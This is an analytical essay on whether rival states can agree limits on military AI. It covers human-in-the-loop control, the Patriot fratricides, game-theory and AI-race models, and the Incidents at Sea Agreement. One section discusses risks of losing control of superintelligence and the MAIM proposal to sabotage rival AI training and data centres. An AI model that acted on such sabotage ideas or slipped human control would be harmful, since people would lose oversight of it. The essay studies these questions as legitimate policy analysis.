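# Shared limits on military AI and other dual-use technology between rival powers

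## Rival powers, dual-use technology and the kinds of limit at issue

States preparing to fight one another have sometimes agreed not to build certain weapons or use certain ways of fighting. For more than a decade, governments have discussed whether they can agree on similar limits for military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), a technology they also want for their civilian economies.

Distrust makes it hard for rival powers to share limits on military AI. For example, two nuclear-armed states might each want AI that can read radar and satellite data faster than their officers can, because they would have only minutes of warning before a missile lands. Each could also lose its cities if the other side's software mistook a test launch for an attack. Both would be safer if both kept a person between the warning and the launch order. But each may suspect that the other has secretly handed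 more of the work to machines, and each may believe that the slower side will lose a war, so a shared rule may not hold.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, European Union law applies the term to items with both uses, "including software and technology", and its control list ranges from nuclear materials to computers, lasers and marine equipment. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. AI is also dual-use, since a program that detects pedestrians in video needs little change to detect soldiers. A flat ban on the equipment would therefore do great harm to the civilian economy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 avoids this by basing its ban on purpose, allowing states to keep dangerous microbes only in the kinds and amounts that medicine and other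 peaceful work justify.

A life-protecting limit is a limit on a technology whose purpose is to prevent mass, accidental or unlawful killing. Plenty of restrictions on dual-use technology have other purposes. The United States restricts China's access to advanced computer chips in order to keep its own lead, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, and a restriction that one rival imposes on another is in any case not a shared one. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

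A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is written into law. Militaries today mostly use self-targeting weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator watching, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). This common practice becomes a norm only once states expect it of each other and object when a state departs from it.

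### What a limit can restrict

Some limits apply to possession. The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention forbids its members to stockpile the mines as well as to lay them, so a member that keeps a stockpile is in breach even if it never lays a mine.

Other limits let states keep a weapon but restrict how they use it. Under the incendiary weapons protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus, a state may own firebombs but may not drop them from the air on a military target inside a concentration of civilians.

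A limit can also specify who makes a decision. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House wording quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. This affirmation doesn't reduce the number of warheads or rule out any targets.

Finally, states can forbid development, which stops a weapon before any army has it. The Biological Weapons Convention combines several of these limits by banning development, production and stockpiling.

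### Three military uses of AI

Public debate tends to run together three uses of AI that raise different problems.

The most widespread military use of AI is probably advice. Programs sort sensor data, recommend targets and propose plans, and an officer decides how to use the results. The ICRC calls these tools decision support systems and treats them separately from autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires. It also describes a plan by the company Scale AI for "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would devise and carry out multi-step actions alongside human staff, and says it is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify these agents. The worry about advice is that a person keeps the decision in name only.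 Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits set out which decisions stay with people.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it strikes when the reading matches a stored "target profile", a generalised description of, say, a type of armoured vehicle. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Such a weapon does not need AI. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, and Just Security points to the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s. Not every drone is an autonomous weapon, since the operator of a remotely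 piloted drone may control both the choice of target and the use of force, as A News notes. Newer autonomous weapons do use AI. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can perceive, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off all radio contact.

The third use is nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors and communications through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. It need not involve an autonomous weapon. AI could help to sort warning data, plan strikes or keep messages moving in a damaged network. People fear that a single error here could have enormous consequences, whereas with autonomous weapons they more often fear many wrongful strikes.

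The three uses need separate rules. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a program that produces a list of targets for an officer. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software used to warn a president that an attack is under way.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, depending on their part in a decision to fire. The American Patriot air-defence system, which tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down, shows the difference because its crew can switch between two modes.

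In semi-automatic mode, the crew is in the loop. The computer classifies a track and helps prepare the shot, but the missile does not launch until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, the crew is on the loop, meaning the system fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the Army wanted automatic mode because an incoming ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to work through each step. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, spent more than 35 years working on the system.

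The Patriot missile system has no setting that puts humans "out of the loop", with nobody supervising it, but Hawley argues that a crew can still end up not supervising it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the 11 Patriot launches brought down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to Breaking Defense. MIT Technology Review reports that three airmen died.

The second accident is more instructive because it happened after commanders had tried to put people back in charge. They had ordered crews to keep launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers "to ready", meaning only to prepare them. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher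 fires. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor hit the F-18.

Hawley concludes that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He adds that people are poor at staying watchful for as long as the supervising role requires, and that officials have said the Army's requirement of "positive human control" was met with little more than "a warm body" at the console. His evidence comes from one weapon, but it has a longer record than almost any other of its kind.

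The vocabulary is not fully settled. Just Security uses "on the loop" to describe a person who supervises the weapon and can intervene. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use the same phrase for a user who controls only the planning of the automation. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Under that definition, Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even with an alert crew at the screens.

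The degree of human involvement also can't be determined from the hardware alone. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a person in the loop. The operator's role depends on the procedure for using the drone, which could change without any change to the drone itself.

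### What the law of armed conflict already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who plans or launches an attack. These duties apply to every weapon, and the CCW's member states reaffirmed in 2019 that this law covers autonomous weapons.

The duty of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered, or who are too badly wounded to fight, are also protected. The status of a person or thing can change quickly. For example, a hotel becomes a lawful target while troops are living in it and may stop being one when they leave.

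Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. An attacker must not go ahead if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. A strike on a bridge might be lawful at night but unlawful at noon, when civilians are crossing it.

Precaution means taking whatever steps are feasible to spare civilians, such as checking what the target is, choosing a better time or a smaller weapon, giving a warning, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out different.

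States disagree about what these duties require when a weapon selects its own target without further input from its user. The duties were also never meant to prevent some deaths. They did not protect the airmen killed in 2003, who were neither civilians nor out of the fight, which is one reason to count accidental killings separately from unlawful ones.

### From unilateral policy to inspected treaty

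Governments can commit themselves to a limit loosely or tightly, and it helps to think of the options as a ladder.

The lowest level of limit is unilateral policy, which a state sets for its own forces. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023, covers autonomous weapons from design to use in battle. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief. Such a policy instructs soldiers, and rivals can read it. Its weakness is that the state can change it alone. In 2026, for example, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

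In a joint statement, the rival also agrees to the limit. The Lima statement is the clearest example, because the official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the American one. The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026, on keeping humans involved in military decisions, is a little weaker because VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks.

A political commitment is a government's public promise to act in a particular way, usually made in an agreed text that other states can join. The United States launched one in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Such a commitment gives others details against which to measure the government's conduct, but it creates no legal duty.

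Confidence-building measures add contact between the two sides. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A hotline lets one side ask the other, soon after something goes wrong, whether it was an accident, but it doesn't limit any weapons.

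A treaty, or legally binding instrument, adds a duty under international law for the states that join, and the duty normally outlasts the government that signed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors also visit the sites that members declare, which provides evidence of whether they are complying. The Biological Weapons Convention is just as binding but has no standing system of verification, or checking that members keep the agreement. War on the Rocks attributes this partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and partly to the difficulty of telling the technology apart from ordinary industry.

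States do not have to climb the rungs in order. Two enemies can share a hotline without having promised each other anything about weapons.

### The rivals and the five positions

The most important rivalry here is between the United States and China, the two main drivers of advanced AI according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Russia's consent also matters because of its nuclear arsenal, its use of AI-equipped drones in Ukraine and its vote in the CCW, where it and the United States have reportedly opposed starting negotiations immediately on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The nuclear balance among the three is uneven. In late 2024, Asia Financial reported that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia about 1,710, and cited a Pentagon estimate that China had 500 operational warheads and would have more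 than 1,000 by 2030.

Five positions compete over whether such states can share life-protecting limits:

1. Competition defeats restraint, because no state will give up a military advantage that it expects its rival to take.
2. Rivals can agree on narrow limits where each is safer if both comply, even while they compete over everything else.
3. Existing law and voluntary rules are enough, provided that states apply them seriously to the new technology.
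4. New binding law is needed, because present rules leave too much room for weapons that kill without adequate human control.
5. Only limits that can be checked will hold, so states should choose what to limit by what they can verify.

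## The view that competition defeats restraint

The sceptics' argument against shared limits holds even if both states mean well and care about human life, provided that neither can see the other's plans and no higher authority will punish a broken promise.

### The security dilemma and Gray's paradox

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the argument its best-known form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The other state then arms too, and both may end up in more danger, even if neither meant to attack. For example, a state might buy a program that finds missile launchers in satellite images because it wants earlier warning of an attack. The same program could find the mobile launchers its rival would need to strike back after a nuclear attack, so the rival has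 to take that possibility seriously, whatever the buyer promises.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when a state cannot tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Military software makes that distinction hard, because an update can give a defensive system an offensive role without changing how it looks from outside. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier, and cheap drones have helped defenders as well as attackers in Ukraine. Jervis still thought states could cooperate more if they reduced the gains from cheating or the harm it can do. Sceptics accept his account of the problem but doubt that rivals can do either for AI.

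Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is available only when states do not need it, a claim known as Gray's paradox. States need limits on weapons when they might go to war with each other, but then they distrust each other too much to accept a limit that matters. Once relations improve enough for them to sign one, the danger has mostly passed. On this view, Britain and the United States could agree tomorrow to keep people in charge of their drones without making anyone safer, while an agreement between the United States and China would either be trivial or fail.

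Gray's paradox is hard to test. If rivals keep a treaty, his followers can reply that it did not matter, and if they break it, that it was bound to fail. A fair test would need a measure of a limit's importance that does not depend on whether states kept it. Hostility alone does not prevent rivals from signing a treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, when each still had thousands of nuclear warheads. Gray also treats hostility as if it were the same on every issue, though two states may want opposite outcomes in Taiwan and the same outcome when a warning computer fails. Still, he identified a real bias, since rivals most easily accept the limits that require them to give up the least.

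### The American case in 2026

Donald Trump has stated the sceptics' view bluntly as US president. Speaking to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins", as quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026). He had already posted much the same line on his social network, adding that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China.

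These statements combine a claim about the technology, that whoever gets it first wins everything, with a dislike of international bodies. Only the claim about the technology supports the sceptics' argument. A president could refuse every UN scheme and still make a deal with Beijing, and Trump's own administration has moved slightly towards one. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences while they set up the AI-incident channel that Trump and Xi had agreed on in September. When Trump agreed to the channel, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. So Washington has accepted an arrangement that does not reduce its capabilities and resisted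 those that might, roughly as Gray would have predicted.

Xi Jinping sounded more willing to cooperate in Shenzhen. He urged the United States and China to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A sceptic would discount this too, because a state that is behind may have less to lose from a slower race.

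### A game with numbers

Game theory makes the sceptics' argument precise enough to check. Suppose two states each choose, in every round, whether to deploy a weapon or hold back. The table shows what one state gets from each outcome in three versions of the game. The numbers are illustrative, and larger is better.

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma with a decisive weapon | Stag hunt |
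|---|---|---|---|
| It deploys alone | 5 | 21 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Both deploy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by deploying, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival deploys. Both states therefore deploy and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

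Repetition offers a way out, because a state can make its future restraint depend on its rival's. Suppose each state holds back until it catches the other deploying, and then deploys in every round from then on. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. Holding back for good is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A cheat gets 5 in each of the k rounds before its rival finds out, then 1 in every later round. That stream is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or:

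d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The term d^k is the weight a government gives today to the moment when its rival catches it cheating. The condition requires that moment to count at least half as much as the present. If discovery takes one round, d must reach 0.50. If it takes four rounds, d must reach 0.84, so a state must be much more patient when cheating is hard to spot. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy, and more secrecy would probably increase k.

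Now suppose that deploying alone is worth 21. The condition becomes d^k ≥ (21 − 3)/(21 − 1) = 0.9, and the threshold for d rises to 0.90 if the rival discovers cheating after one round and 0.97 if it takes four. If a round lasts a year, a government needing 0.97 can discount the next year by only about 3%. That allowance has to cover ordinary impatience, the chance of losing office, and the chance that the agreement will collapse for some unrelated reason. Few governments could honestly claim to be that patient. But if the rival would discover cheating within four months, the threshold falls to 0.73, and the government can discount the next year by about 27%.

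A decisive technology also weakens the punishment, because a cheat in this game suffers only when its rival deploys too, and a rival that has lost for good can't do that. If the payoff is again 5 and discovery takes one round, but that round gives the cheat a probability q of a permanent lead worth 5 in every later round, the condition becomes d(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. With a one-in-four chance of a permanent lead, d must reach 0.67. With an even chance, no amount of patience is enough. Trump's slogan describes the extreme case, and if he is right about the technology, the threat of retaliation can't by itself sustain a limit on it.

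The calculation depends on what leaders believe. A government that thinks the next AI model will determine which country dominates the century will cheat, even if the model turns out to be ordinary. By the same reasoning, limits are easier to keep on weapons that nobody expects to end the competition. A better drone might win some battles, but the losing country would usually survive and could build its own the next year.

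The model overstates the prospects for restraint in one respect, because both sides deploying in every round is also a stable outcome. Meeting the condition shows that restraint could last once the two sides have it, but not how enemies would get there. The rule of deploying forever after one violation is also brittle, because a false report of cheating would end the agreement just as a true one would. Most governments would want a way to investigate first.

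### When both sides want the same thing

Sceptics usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis also discussed the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and leaves only because he fears that somebody else will.

With the stag-hunt payoffs in the table, joint restraint is worth 4 and deploying alone only 3, so a state that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to deploy. If the state is unsure and gives this a probability of p, its expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from deploying. Holding back is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. Anything that raises trust from 60% to 70% would therefore change the decision, even without punishment, whereas no amount of trust would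 make restraint the better choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Different uses of military AI resemble different games. The decision to launch nuclear weapons looks closest to a stag hunt. A state that handed this decision to a machine while its rival kept a person in charge would gain some minutes but run a greater risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A state with missiles hidden at sea doesn't need those minutes to retaliate. Some officers would disagree, because they worry that a strike could kill the leadership before it can give an order, and they see a real use for automation in that case.

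Drones that choose their own targets, such as Russia's V2U, are closer to the prisoner's dilemma. They can work through jamming, so if only one army had them, it would probably gain ground and its opponent would probably lose soldiers. Targeting and planning software looks like a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating is discovered slowly, because outsiders can't see whether officers at a headquarters check the software's advice or merely approve it.

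For superintelligence, the game depends on how likely leaders think an accident is. Suppose deploying alone is worth 21 if all goes well but −100 if people lose control of the system. On average, deploying alone is worth less than the 3 from joint restraint once the chance of losing control passes about 15%. A leader who puts that chance at 1% still faces a prisoner's dilemma, with much more to gain from deploying alone than from joint restraint, while a leader who puts it at 30% has no reason to cheat on a rival he trusts to hold back.

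Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, told a House committee that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall 2025). He wanted the United States to outcompete China commercially and militarily, but he was open to a narrow deal on superintelligence if both sides could verify it. He seems to disagree with Trump more about how dangerous superintelligence is than about how far to trust China.

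### Models of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger of haste when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by choosing less safety. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

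If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of n teams settles on a safety level of m/(ne), or on full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Here e is the enmity between teams, and m sets how much skill counts compared with taking risks. With m = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. For two teams, either halving the enmity or doubling m removes the danger completely.

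Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information increases the risk of disaster. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader sets its safety level at its capability lead over the runner-up, divided by e. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would drop its own precautions and overtake it. For two fully hostile teams with m = 1, the average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

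This result is hard to reconcile with the American case against guardrails. American officials tend to claim both that the United States has a large lead over China and that it has little room for caution. Trump told the UN that the United States leads "by a lot", but in the model, a large lead lets the leader be careful without losing. The argument that caution would make the United States lose the race is stronger if China is close behind.

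*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how information about capabilities affects states racing to deploy a dangerous new military technology. In this model, too, each state trades safety against performance, and a disaster would harm all of them. The paper compares races in which capabilities are unknown to everyone, known privately, and known publicly. It also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the probability of victory.

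More decisive races were usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities could reduce competition if states learned that they were far apart, or intensify it if they learned that they were close. Openness about capabilities is therefore risky for arms controllers, because its effect depends on what it reveals.

Armstrong's teams run a single race and cannot make promises, inspect rivals or punish cheating, so the model can show how bad things may get without an agreement but not that an agreement would fail. Models that play out over time give more mixed results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of a common disaster. The firms can race endlessly if that risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for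 them to keep pacing themselves.

Armstrong's team found that knowing about rivals' progress adds danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy undermines restraint. Both can be right. A team that learns a rival is close has a reason to hurry if there is no agreement between them. But once rivals are holding back, secrecy lets one of them cheat without the other noticing.

The chance of exposure can greatly reduce the incentive to skip safety precautions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams choose in each round whether to take precautions and share the benefits in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team that is found out gets nothing from that round. Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a team's speed. An unsafe team would then take two-thirds of the benefit against a safe rival, instead of half, so a one-in-four chance of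 exposure would cancel the gain, leaving aside the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first. Military secrets may be harder to expose than unsafe products, and militaries have no customers who could leave over safety.

Falling behind seems to matter as much as hostility. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a defence ministry would behave, but the pattern suggests that a limit is at particular risk when one side believes it is falling behind.

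*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a more conditional result. It models rival states that might deploy a technology before they know how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds off deploying the technology unless it catches up. Such restraint is in doubt when the rivals are bitterly hostile and the trailing state is capable, a description that fits the United States and China.

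A trade may still be possible. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because each side would lose something by leaving. But when being ahead is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. The United States would have to reverse much of its policy on advanced chips to offer such a trade.

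### Deterrence by sabotage

Threats might hold back a decisive technology even if promises can't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival states deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The proposed arrangement is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI before becoming Meta's chief AI officer.

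They start out about as pessimistic as Gray. They think a voluntary halt would fail because militaries want the same hazardous capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the halt. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. They also fear that leaders in a race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. By comparison, when scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

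The case for sabotage is that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. A state will therefore try to disable the project before it is finished.

A state would escalate in stages, beginning with spying and then moving to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a model's training so that the finished model performs poorly. It could go on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next stage would be missile strikes, which Hendrycks and his co-authors think are probably unnecessary, and the last would be attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They argue that defence is impractical, because a data centre buried deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and could raise spending to several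 hundred billion dollars.

In the earlier game, sabotage lowers the expected payoff from deploying alone. If a disabled project earns nothing and the prize is 5, a 40% chance of successful sabotage reduces the expected payoff to 3, the same as joint restraint. When the prize is 21, the chance of success has to be 86% to have the same effect. The more decisive the technology, the more reliable sabotage must be, and a state that doubts its rival's ability to sabotage it may deploy anyway.

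*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the arrangement is stable only if both sides have enough visibility into each other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They also suggest that an AI system could protect a site's secrets by inspecting it and reporting only whether it complied, though they call the idea speculative.

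Another objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that this kind of deterrence risks military escalation. A government whose flagship data centre fails might not know whether the cause was a fault, a warning or the start of a larger attack. The proposed remedies are an escalation ladder that both sides understand, better cyberweapons so that states don't have to use missiles, and data centres far from cities. Remote sites would save lives if deterrence failed. Agreeing on a ladder would be harder, because states benefit from covert sabotage partly by being able to deny it.

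Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the balance would last. If AI-driven surveillance and better security made projects very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. MAIM's designers anticipate part of this problem and recommend formal understandings against fortifying data centres, by analogy with the 1972 missile-defence treaty. But that would be a form of arms control, and it would require rivals too distrustful to limit AI to agree to stay vulnerable to each other's attacks. MAIM's designers also urge states to protect AI models from theft by terrorists and other rogue actors, but security good enough for that would make spying and sabotage harder for rival governments.

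Precedent gives only modest support to the idea of sabotaging a rival's AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Neither Iran nor Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a case closer to the present rivalry, in which the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so attacking its AI projects would be a much graver decision.

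MAIM also covers only a small part of military AI, the giant projects that might give one state lasting dominance. No state would bomb a data centre because a rival had improved the targeting software on its drones. For ordinary military uses, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend competition. They consider AI-enabled weapons and the careful integration of AI into command and control increasingly essential to military strength, but they also say that engineering alone can't ensure meaningful human control over such systems.

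## The view that rivals can agree on narrow limits that serve both

Two states can prepare to fight each other and still share an interest in not fighting by mistake. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, built a theory of arms control on that shared interest in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. Such cooperation need not shrink anyone's arsenal, as Schelling also noted in *The Future of Arms Control* (also 1961). For example, a state that moves its missiles from exposed bases to submarines might end up with more missiles, but both sides might still be safer because the state would no longer have to fire quickly for fear of losing them.

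Schelling illustrated the danger with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may only want to leave, and the householder may be glad to let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Both would benefit from a safe way to back off, and they could use it without thinking well of each other.

A limit is self-enforcing when each side would do worse by breaking it, even if nobody punished the breach. Drivers keep to the same side of the road for this reason. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre give a wartime example in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An army has a selfish motive to take prisoners, because refusing to accept surrender gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

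Supporters of this view concede a good deal to the sceptics. If a state gains by breaking a limit, as it might with drones that work through jamming, Schelling's argument gives no reason to expect restraint. The argument applies where the rivals' situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best by keeping the limit if the other does too. Supporters have to show that such cases matter.

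### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Supporters' favourite example comes from the Cold War navies. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed each other closely, and crews often tried to intimidate the other side. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with two Soviet warships on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the American carrier Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed, killing the bomber's crew. A nervous captain could have mistaken either encounter for an attack.

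The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each. William Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the naval staffs who ran the talks, kept to practical matters and avoided political attention. The head of the Soviet navy and the US Navy secretary signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

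Under its rules, ships must stay well clear of each other and must not manoeuvre in ways that hinder the other side's formations, for instance by cutting across a carrier's path as it launches aircraft. Ships spying on the other fleet must keep far enough away to avoid a collision (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They must use recognised flag, sound and light signals to show what they are about to do, and must signal when exercising with submerged submarines.

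Each side also generally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger shipping or aircraft, according to FAS. It reports incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the two navies meet every year to review the agreement. A 1973 protocol added a ban on simulated attacks against non-military ships.

None of this restricted the size or weapons of either fleet. A captain who obeyed gave up the chance to frighten his opponent but was less likely to wreck his own ship. Each crew could see and photograph the other's violations, so neither navy needed inspections.

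The annual review faced its hardest test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy had sent a landing ship, the Harlan County, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and it accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the American chief of naval operations considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then accuse the United States of breaching the agreement. He also argued that the review existed to deal with violations like those alleged in the Barents Sea. The Americans went to Moscow, where their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Americans raised the incidents and declined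 the more lavish entertainment.

Most of the evidence that dangerous incidents became rarer is testimony from people who ran the agreement. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped." He added that the Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman had an interest in praising an agreement his navy managed, and better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of the improvement. But he described particular practices ending after particular complaints, during some of the worst years of the Cold War, which better relations can't explain as easily.

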